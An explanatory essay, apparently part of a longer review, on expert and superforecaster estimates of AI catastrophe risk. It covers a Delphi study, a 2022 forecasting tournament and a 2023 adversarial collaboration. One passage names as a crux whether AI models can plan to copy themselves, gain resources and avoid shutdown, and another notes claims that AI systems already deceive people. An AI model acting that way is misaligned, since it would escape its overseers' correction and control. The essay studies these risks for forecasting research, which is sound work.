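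The 24 probabilities also cannot be added together. Eighteen risks at 10% each would come to 180%. If they were independent, the chance that at least one of them led to catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they always occurred together, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability, and they expect the risks to be correlated. Some of the risks also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon would count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", so adding the two probabilities would count the same disaster twice.

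Still, the study's five-year horizon gives it an advantage over most forecasts about advanced AI, because people will be able to check some of the results in 2030. They may disagree about which category an event belongs to, though. If criminals use AI to cause $150 billion of damage in 2028, that will clearly be a catastrophe, but it will be less clear whether the cause was a weapon, a dangerous capability, a security flaw or a race between companies.

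### How a consensus can hide dissent

Participants also used a five-point scale to rate how vulnerable various groups were to each risk and how responsible those groups were for dealing with it. They mostly considered users and the general public the most vulnerable. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

For these ratings, Saeri and colleagues declared a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. (Their supplementary notes give the second figure as 50%.) Suppose 20 experts rate how responsible cloud companies are for discrimination by AI, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily responsible). Thirteen answer 2, five answer 3, and two answer 5. The median is 2, with 90% of answers within one point of it and 65% exactly on it. This counts as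 a consensus that cloud companies are minimally responsible, even though two experts gave the highest possible rating. Those two may have held their view for three rounds and explained it at length, and they may be the only panel members who have worked for a cloud company. With 163 raters, there could be a consensus despite 16 such dissenters.

Critics raised a similar objection to Gordon and Helmer in 1964, saying that their medians and quartiles were biased against anyone with an unusual view, who might be right. Gordon and Helmer replied that Delphi gives dissenters a chance to persuade everyone else, but admitted that they should have pressed harder for the minority's reasons and let the panel criticise those reasons. Saeri and colleagues did circulate reasons and published a selection, but readers who use only the consensus ratings will miss them.

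Consensus was much more common at the top of the scale. It occurred in 81% of cases where the median vulnerability rating was 5, but in only 14% of those where it was 3. Experts may well find it easier to agree about extremes, but some of the difference is arithmetic. The median can be 5 only if at least half the raters choose 5, which comes close to meeting the second condition, whereas it can be 3 even if hardly anyone chooses 3.

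For 18 AI risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10%, but they disagreed sharply. The consensus rule did not apply to these probabilities, so the result does not mean the experts agreed that each risk had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

### How far it crossed disciplines

The participants included AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists. Of those who reported their type of employer, about 45% worked at universities and 4% at leading AI companies. The study does not break participants down by academic field, so readers can't tell how many were economists or political scientists, or whether these groups answered differently.

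People rated the severity of a risk only if they said they had relevant expertise. The number who did so ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the lack of transparency in AI systems. The restriction is a sensible precaution against uninformed guesses, and Gordon and Helmer had recommended something like it after finding that less informed answers diluted those of the best experts. But it also means that specialists mostly rated risks in their own fields, such as weapons or inequality. Environmental harm and cyberattacks both received a 12% chance of catastrophe under mitigation, but those estimates come from different, though overlapping, groups of people, and one group may be more pessimistic than the other.

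The separation was incomplete because experts could claim as many areas as they liked, and on average they claimed more than eight of the 24. Some probably overstated their expertise, although many people who work on AI risk may know eight areas well enough to estimate the probability of a catastrophe in each. If some did overstate it, the study had less specialist knowledge than it appeared to have, but more people looking across several risks.

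Participants all compared the full set of 24 risks in only one question, where they chose up to three that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of participants, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so the leading concern was only about twice as popular as expected by chance. The order also differed from the severity ratings. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among participants' concerns but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside participants' own fields may have especially stood out to them, or that participants cared about harms the severity scale didn't capture.

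The common scale did not work for one risk, which concerned the welfare of AI systems, because its ten types of harm did not include harm to an AI. Some participants tried to reframe the question in terms of human rights, and others seem to have considered the harm to people instead. Saeri and colleagues left these ratings out of the main charts and warn against reading the low scores as a judgment that the issue is unimportant.

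### Who takes part in a study of AI risk

The most obvious objection to the high probabilities is that worried people are more likely to volunteer. Saeri and colleagues recruited partly through a public form where people could nominate themselves. Of the 826 people they invited directly or on a colleague's recommendation, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the volunteers may have been more concerned than other experts, and that people may be especially concerned about the areas they work on.

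The entry requirements probably make this worse. The study defined an expert as someone with substantial knowledge or experience of identifying, assessing or addressing harms from AI. People who think those harms are minor seldom spend two years working on them. A labour economist who has studied automation for decades and expects it to go smoothly might not qualify, or might not bother to reply to the invitation. More rounds can't correct for this, because participants hear only from one another.

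Saeri and colleagues preferred specialists to superforecasters because they doubted that generalists could distinguish between 24 technical risks. That choice is reasonable for ranking the risks but less convincing for estimating their probabilities, and the study had no superforecasters answer the same questions for comparison. The ranking is probably more trustworthy than the probabilities, because a general tendency to worry would raise all 24 figures but might leave their order much the same. The panels' differing degrees of pessimism could still distort the ranking.

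### Disagreements about facts and about responsibility

Saeri and colleagues consider the remaining disagreement about vulnerability largely empirical, since better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to a risk. They consider the remaining disagreement about responsibility largely normative. For example, more data won't settle whether a cloud company should answer for what its customers' AI systems do, because that depends on how much weight one gives to indirect causes and on where the law ought to place liability.

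The distinction between factual and moral judgments is useful, but the ratings don't separate them cleanly. Participants had to give a single score for responsibility, which covered an actor's obligation to deal with a risk, its ability to do so and its causal contribution. The last two are at least partly factual. Two comments about discrimination show how factual and moral judgments get mixed up. One participant couldn't see how anyone could hold infrastructure providers responsible without giving up privacy. Another thought them highly responsible because many developers simply switch on the provider's tool for detecting bias and trust it. Researchers could check that claim about developers. If it is true, the first participant might well change the score without changing any moral view.

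A Delphi study can show participants such a disagreement, but it doesn't make them work out what would resolve it. In the rounds on AI systems with goals of their own, some experts wrote that today's systems have no real goals, while others pointed to evidence that these systems can already deceive people. Each side could read the other's comments and leave its numbers unchanged. For disagreements that Delphi leaves unresolved, Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on tests that could show who is right.

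In 2023 the Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, published the answers of 55 specialists to 22 questions about how governments should manage the transition to artificial general intelligence. It then turned their ideas into possible regulations and models of global governance, and asked a wider international panel to rate them in a "real-time" Delphi, which has no separate rounds. Participants answer online, immediately see the group's ratings and comments, and can revise their answers until the survey closes.

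These studies mainly asked what governments ought to do, whereas Saeri and colleagues also asked how likely various harms were. An open invitation to lawyers, diplomats and philosophers makes sense for questions about policy, because a regulation that looks elegant to a computer scientist may be impossible to enforce. But the resulting ratings record what panellists favour, not what they expect to happen. A panel can strongly favour an international AI agency while thinking that the major powers will never agree to one, and later events cannot show whether its ratings were accurate.

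## The 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute paid experts and superforecasters to try to change one another's minds about threats to humanity. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the two groups on the same teams and offered prizes for useful arguments as well as accurate forecasts. A Delphi study, by contrast, shows participants the reasons behind other people's answers but gives them little incentive to engage with those reasons. At the end of the tournament, the two groups still disagreed widely about whether AI would cause human extinction.

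### Who took part and how it worked

The tournament began with 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate, while the other 15 studied long-run risks in general. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a 2024 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, Karger, an economist who helped to run the tournament, explains that nobody had systematically asked specialists in all these fields the same questions. People often cited the estimates in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, but those were one person's views. Other published figures were hard to compare because they were based on different definitions of "risk". The organisers therefore spent about six months writing definitions, including one of about three pages for a catastrophe caused by AI.

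There were 59 questions. Everyone had to forecast the main risks to humanity, and each person also received a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions. The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the fields. They discussed the questions online and revised their forecasts.
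3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who argued and revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts, and its members could revise one last time.

At every stage, people also wrote down their reasons, which came to more than five million words. The design follows the best-supported advice from the experiments on group discussion, but it took a lot of time, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

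### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

The organisers offered each person between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. For short-run questions, they set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, calculated with a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to score best by reporting what they believe. Teammates also voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

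For questions about 2100, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. A bonus for accuracy would not have worked because most participants won't live to collect it, and nobody would be alive to collect one for correctly predicting human extinction.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain the reasoning in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Suppose two separate teams of forecasters with good records must each predict the other's median answer. If the first team expects the second to study the question carefully and answer honestly, its best prediction of the second team's answer should be its own best estimate of the truth. The organisers can score that prediction within days.

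The idea behind reciprocal scoring goes back to John Maynard Keynes's example of a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick. A reader with unusual taste does better by ignoring that taste. Reciprocal scoring has the same weakness. If all the forecasters expect one another to write 50%, each of them does best by writing 50%, however much they know. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that the method works only if its rules make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive.

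There is some evidence that rewarding people for predicting superforecasters' answers can improve accuracy. Karger told 80,000 Hours about an experiment that divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups. One group forecast short-run events without a reward for accuracy, another was rewarded for accuracy, and the third was rewarded for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and more accurate than the unrewarded group.

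Rewarding people for predicting others' answers can discourage them from reporting their own beliefs about extinction. Someone who believes there is a 10% chance that AI will cause extinction, but knows that superforecasters will say about 0.4%, earns more by writing 0.4%. The organisers therefore asked for three numbers on each long-run question: the person's own forecast, a prediction of the superforecasters' answer and a prediction of the experts' answer. They rewarded only the two predictions, so participants had no financial reason to make their own long-run forecasts accurate, and the tournament's headline results come from those forecasts.

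*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) reports that participants who were better at predicting other participants' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is weak evidence that the lower probabilities are more reliable. Superforecasters were better predictors overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups predicted experts' answers about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, and a typical member can predict the group's median by assuming that everyone else agrees. Among experts, too, the better predictors gave lower probabilities, but an expert with a low estimate already holds a view closer to the superforecasters', which makes their answers easier to predict.

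### The long-run forecasts

In the tournament, extinction meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. These are the median probabilities for 2100. The expert figures for each specific cause come from specialists in that field, while those for all causes include every expert.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
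|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |

Experts and superforecasters both put the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, so the experts were not more pessimistic about everything. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, which gave forecasters a record to start from, but no such record exists for advanced AI.

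The two groups disagreed much less about AI's capabilities than about its dangers and other effects. The median expert expected advanced AI, which the tournament defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2060. But AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% or 3%. In their written arguments, people who worried about AI expected rapid progress, doubted that developers could give AI systems human values, and thought that society would hand over control because the systems were so useful. Sceptics expected progress to slow and governments to regulate. Many also pointed out how hard it would be to kill people in remote places, which is important if 5,000 survivors are enough to avoid extinction.

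A survey after the tournament asked what the risk of extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the median estimate rose from about 0.2% to 1% among superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among AI experts. Experts still thought extinction was six times as likely as superforecasters did. The expert figures come from fewer than 25 people, but they suggest that the groups disagreed mostly about what would happen after the technology arrived, which depends on politics and economics as well as computer science.

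This disagreement can change practical conclusions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of faster science against the danger of engineered pandemics, treats the tournament's forecasts as the best available estimates of future biological catastrophes. Its results depend heavily on whether one uses the experts' figures or the superforecasters'. Karger recommends trying both and being less confident in any conclusion that holds with only one. Some conclusions hold with both. For example, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different risks.

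The absolute numbers are less reliable than the ranking. The organisers also questioned several hundred members of the public, whose median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%, between the experts' and the superforecasters'. When the organisers showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. In a later version, the organisers removed the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest number on the list. They may have meant only "very unlikely" and picked a number that seemed to express it. Superforecasters have more practice with probabilities, and AI experts have often thought about this question before, so both groups would probably change their answers less, but as of 2024 nobody had tested either group this way.

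### Four months of argument

At the first stage, the median AI expert gave a 6% chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.5%. By the end, these figures had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the experts' median went from twelve times the superforecasters' to about eight times. The superforecasters' slight drop moved them away from the experts' view.

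Persuasion may not explain all of the experts' shift. Karger mentions that they may have been reacting to news at the time. Dropout could also have lowered the median without anyone changing their mind. If five experts say 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, the median is 6%, but it falls to 3% if the two most worried leave. Karger doubts that the people who left would have changed their views much, but that doesn't rule out this effect.

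Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They say this would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents, who update their probabilities on all the evidence. A Bayesian would count it as evidence that dozens of capable people had reached a very different answer. An expert should therefore have asked what people with excellent forecasting records had noticed, and a superforecaster should have asked what AI specialists knew.

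Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues find the result less puzzling if participants were ordinary people who looked for evidence that supported what they already thought, and did so more freely when the question was too distant for anyone to prove them wrong. This explanation fits the finding that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and the finding that they overestimated how worried others were. Neither finding shows that they were wrong about AI, because someone who correctly saw a danger that would take decades to develop could make the same kind of forecasts and also overestimate how many people had noticed it.

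Each side could also find a respectable reason to discount the other's views. Karger recalls an exchange in which an expert relied on Ord's estimates, a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence, and they made no progress. The groups also had different backgrounds. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI a major threat. The tournament may have missed some of the people who disagreed most. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, and some of the most worried experts may have felt that they had more urgent work to do.

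The payments probably didn't help much. Participants could win money for writing something their teammates found useful, but they earned nothing for improving their own extinction forecasts after reading what their teammates wrote.

### Did participants know the arguments?

Alexander objected that many participants barely knew the arguments about AI risk. If so, the tournament is better evidence of what happens when busy people exchange first impressions than of whether informed people can persuade one another.

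Some participants' recollections support this. One said that only about a third of the team joined the discussion. Another saw people give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is inconsistent because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. A superforecaster who was more worried than most recalled that many colleagues dismissed recent progress in AI as the latest round of hype. One colleague considered it a mystery how an AI system could ever understand causality, and the superforecaster had some success persuading them by pointing out existing research on the problem. The exchange is a good example of persuasion, but it also shows how little some forecasters knew about the field.

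Participants had little time to learn about each question. The organisers asked for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and encouraged people to concentrate on at least 15 questions. Anyone who did the minimum for 16 weeks had about three hours per question for reading, forecasting, writing and arguing. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release gave millions of people their first direct experience of a capable language model.

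Karger read the discussions as they happened and thought some were excellent, while others resembled children arguing about something they didn't understand. He replied to critics that people can always complain that a study's participants should have spent longer on it, and that this tournament got more engagement from experts and superforecasters than earlier studies of the same risks. Both points are fair, but they don't show that the participants knew enough. The 2023 project by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues is a better answer, because its participants spent much longer on AI alone and still disagreed widely. Ignorance of the arguments therefore probably wasn't the main reason for the disagreement, though it may well have made individual forecasts worse. Karger would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure.

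### Checking 38 answers in 2025

By mid-2025, the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (apparently counting different dates and parts of a question separately). Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The superforecasters and these experts were both far more accurate than educated members of the public.

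To measure how far each group had underestimated AI, the Forecasting Research Institute looked up the probabilities each had given to AI's actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The benchmarks were MATH, which consists of competition math problems, MMLU, which tests knowledge of dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts.

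| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. The outcomes are closely related, because general improvements in language models contributed to all of them. Someone who started with equal confidence in both groups' views of AI progress should therefore now favour the experts' by a ratio that is probably much nearer to the two to four that a single question would give. Four independent outcomes would have given a ratio of about 65 to 1. AI experts also did better than superforecasters in Todd's scoring of later forecasts.

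Experts were more accurate than superforecasters about AI, but less accurate on two questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. This may be because specialists tend to expect rapid progress in the technology they study, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. If so, the experts' better AI forecasts don't necessarily reflect a deeper understanding of AI.

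Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours such methods. Pooling forecasts helped, but even the median forecast did not clearly beat extending the trend.

The organisers had hoped that accuracy on the short-run questions would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. The most and least accurate quarters of participants did not hold consistently different views about extinction.

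Karger told 80,000 Hours that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried gave similar median forecasts on short-run questions, so their accuracy on those questions doesn't show whether either group is more likely to be right about the long run. If a worried person and a sceptic both gave a 5% chance to an AI winning a gold medal by 2025, the medal counts equally against both, even if only one expects disaster by 2100. To separate them, the organisers would have needed questions that divided the two groups and could be answered within a few years.

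More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If it happens, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if it doesn't, the result will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

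## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on existential risk from AI

The short-run questions in the 2022 tournament could not show whose long-run views to trust. The following spring, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people with opposing views and asked them to find better questions, called cruxes, whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change someone's forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers called the project an adversarial collaboration, after a method that psychologists use to settle disputes about experiments.

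### Designing a test with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree design a study together instead of publishing separate papers followed by comments and replies, as they usually would. Each side must describe the other's view fairly and say in advance what results would shift its own. A neutral arbiter often settles disputes.

The earliest project listed in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) dates from 1988. Gary Latham had found that people work about as hard for goals a boss assigns as for goals they help to set, while Miriam Erez had found that helping to set them made a large difference. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they ran new experiments together and traced most of the conflict to how each had presented the assigned goals. Latham had explained the goals and encouraged people to meet them, whereas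 Erez had stated them curtly.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman took part in several such projects and argued in 2003 that they would bring research closer to "the ideal of science as a cumulative social product". They remain rare and seldom produce a clear winner. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, rigidity-of-extremes, or symmetry*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested three rival views about who is slowest to revise their beliefs when they see evidence: conservatives, people at both political extremes, or no group in particular. After two studies with 6,181 Americans, they concluded that the answer depends on the question asked.

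Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people from 18 projects about their experience, and 29 people from 13 projects replied. When asked whether either side had changed its beliefs, about 34% described a change, 24% said there had been none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, such as that each theory held under different conditions. The share who changed their own minds may be lower than 34%, because some respondents were describing their opponents. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side more than their own, and five people complained that their opponents had not changed their beliefs enough.

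Respondents were more positive about the research itself. Most thought it better than their other work, none thought it worse, and 27 of the 29 would consider another adversarial collaboration. They probably had the best experiences, though, since nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Tetlock and Clark have also taken part in such projects.

It is also difficult to find a test that matters to everyone. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that looking for experiments about which every theory makes a prediction can lead to tests of peripheral claims. The danger is greater for forecasts about 2100 because nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, whereas Latham and Erez could run the experiment they disagreed about. The participants in 2023 had to settle for events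 that might be early signs of extinction.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

The sceptics came from the 2022 tournament. All had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%, and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

For the worried group, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for people who would probably put the risk above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew the subject well.

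The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The sceptics prepared by reading essays on AI risk, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists. Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and tried to think of cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

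Organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each to answer and four that took about an hour each. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. The organisers then worked out what each person's forecast of catastrophe would have to be if the event didn't happen.

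By the end, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The most worried sceptic gave 2% and the least worried member of the other group gave 2.4%, so the two groups still did not overlap.

### Why people changed their forecasts

Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six gave reasons that had little to do with the sceptics. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, they thought that governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected, or that regulation was more likely to help. A fourth had found that the record of *Homo sapiens* driving other human species to extinction was less bleak than they had believed. A fifth said the discussions and short forecasts had made them take more seriously a future in which AI takes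 control but doesn't kill everyone. The sixth gave no reason.

Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing error. One who raised their forecast had come to worry about a period in which AI systems would be gaining power over people without yet being clearly superior to them. One who lowered their forecast expected regulation to restrict open-source work and slow AI development. Another cut theirs from 0.1% to 0.01%, then doubled it to 0.02% because most other people's forecasts were higher.

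One sceptic, who started with a forecast of one in 100 million, saw about an even chance that events over the next seven years would change it, and thought that any change would almost certainly be upwards. The sceptic realised that this meant the forecast was already too low, and multiplied it by ten. The reasoning is sound, because anyone who expects to be more worried later, on average, should be more worried now.

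The study had no comparison group that spent eight weeks thinking about AI without meeting opponents. Such a group might have changed its estimates just as much, given how much AI was in the news. The drop of five percentage points in the worried group's median is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive the sceptics were.

### Value of information

Value of information measures how far a person expects the answer to a question to move their own forecast. Call the crux C and the catastrophe U. Rosenberg and colleagues use a measure from information theory, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to compare a new forecast p with an old forecast q:

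KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It is zero when the forecasts are the same and grows as they move apart. It comes from a scoring rule that gives forecasters the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. If p is the right probability, KL(p, q) is how much better someone can expect to score by saying p instead of q. The value of information averages this over the two possible answers:

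VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U if not C), P(U))

Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples, and in both the crux has a 20% chance of happening. The last three rows follow from the formula, with base-10 logarithms.

| | Worried participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 25% | 1% |
| Forecast if the crux happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
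| Value of information | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Highest possible value | 0.244 | 0.0243 |
| Share of the highest possible value | about 5% | about 9.5% |

In each column, the two later forecasts, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average to the present one. For the worried participant, 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. The crux would reassure this person if it happened, so they become slightly more worried if it doesn't.

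A question has the highest possible value if its answer would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. That maximum is ten times lower for the sceptic, who is already almost sure of the answer and so has little left to learn. Starting from a low probability also limits how far sceptics can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or above, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

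Rosenberg and colleagues chose these examples to match the best questions they found. For the median worried participant, the most informative question scored 5.3% of what a perfect question would, and for the median sceptic, 9.5%. These scores are low, but nobody had previously applied these measures to questions about AI, so there is no standard for comparison.

A more serious problem is that the measure relies on people knowing how they would react. Worried participants often said that particular new policies would hardly change their forecasts, but some of them then lowered theirs during the project because policymakers had started paying attention.

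### Value of discrimination

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them any closer together. Value of discrimination measures how far the answer is expected to narrow or widen the gap between their forecasts, a and b. Rosenberg and colleagues measure the gap in both directions:

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

The value of discrimination is the gap now minus the expected gap once the answer is known:

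VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if C + P(not C) × D if not C]

The two people should converge if the result is positive and move apart if it is negative. Since they may disagree about P(C), Rosenberg and colleagues combine their probabilities using the geometric mean of odds.

That combined probability is more important than it looks, because **if both people think the crux is equally likely, they cannot expect the gap to shrink**. Suppose they agree that its probability is p. Let a₁ and b₁ be their forecasts if it happens, and a₀ and b₀ their forecasts if it doesn't. Each person's present forecast is the average of their two later ones, so subtracting one person's from the other's gives:

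a − b = p × (a₁ − b₁) + (1 − p) × (a₀ − b₀)

The left side is today's gap in percentage points, and it equals the right side, which is the average of the two possible later gaps. If one answer would make the sceptic the more worried of the two, the average size of the gap grows. The same holds for D because it is convex, so its average over the two answers can't be lower than its value for the average forecasts.

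Ratios behave differently. For example, a worried person at 20% and a sceptic at 1% might agree that a crux has an even chance of happening. The worried person would go to 39% if it happened and to 1% if it didn't, while the sceptic would stay at 1% either way. The gap is 19 points now and would become either 38 or 0, which averages 19. The worried person's forecast is now 20 times the sceptic's and would become either 39 times as high or the same. The geometric mean of those two ratios is about 6. So the rule holds for percentage points and for D, but someone who measures disagreement as a ratio could expect progress even from a crux to which both sides assign the same probability.

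On the measure Rosenberg and colleagues used, any expected convergence has to come from the two people disagreeing about how likely the crux is, which would let them bet on it.

### The best crux

The question that did most to narrow the gap was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models can make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median worried participant 25%. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

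There were 121 ways to pair a sceptic with a worried participant. For 49 of those pairs, some version of this question was the best crux resolving by 2030, and the next best question came first for only seven. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the pair in the middle of the ranking, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, worried | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
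| Catastrophe, forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The combined chance of a positive finding is 22.2%. With that weight, D falls by 5.35%, which is the basis for the study's main claim that its best crux would close about 5% of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues report this as a fall from 22.7 points to 21.5, apparently by applying the same percentage to the gap in points. Averaging the last two rows directly gives 21.7, so the gap would shrink by about one point either way.

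Only Blake expects the gap to narrow. The expected gap is still 22.7 points using Yael's own probability of 31.5%, and 20.9 using Blake's 15%. Blake expects Yael to come down by almost two points as the years pass without a dangerous finding. The 5% is a compromise between their expectations.

If evaluators found the abilities, Blake would hardly move and Yael would become much more worried, so the gap between them would grow. Most of the expected convergence comes from Yael becoming less worried if evaluators don't find them.

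The worried participants disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Others would have found it somewhat reassuring, because it would mean that evaluators were good enough to catch the problem and that governments might respond. The wording was also open to dispute. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that, for large models that need specialised servers, one reading of the criteria would require AI to do work that takes a team of human engineers. AI agents in late 2026 are far more capable than in 2023, which makes a positive answer more plausible, but such an answer requires all three abilities, and the question stays open until the end of 2030.

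### Whose change of mind would count

Among the questions due to be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of AI-caused extinction at 5% or more. For the worried group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would say their estimate of the risk had halved.

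If the alignment researchers did so, the median worried participant would lower their estimate of existential risk from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's estimate would not change. This made it the question expected to widen the gap between the groups the most. Riley, a worried participant, put the risk at 30% and gave the event a 20% chance. Riley's estimate would fall to 15% if it happened and rise to about 34% if it didn't. Claire, a sceptic, put the risk at one in a billion, gave the event a 1% chance and would keep the same estimate either way. Since their combined probability for the event is below 5%, Riley will probably end up more worried, and the expected gap between them grows from 30 points to about 33.

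The METR question has the opposite effect because it concerns bad news. In both cases, the sceptic thinks the event is less likely than the worried person does. If an alarming event doesn't happen, the worried person becomes less worried and their views move closer together, whereas their views move further apart if a reassuring event doesn't happen.

It is reasonable to treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but it is an unsatisfying crux because it leaves open what that evidence would be.

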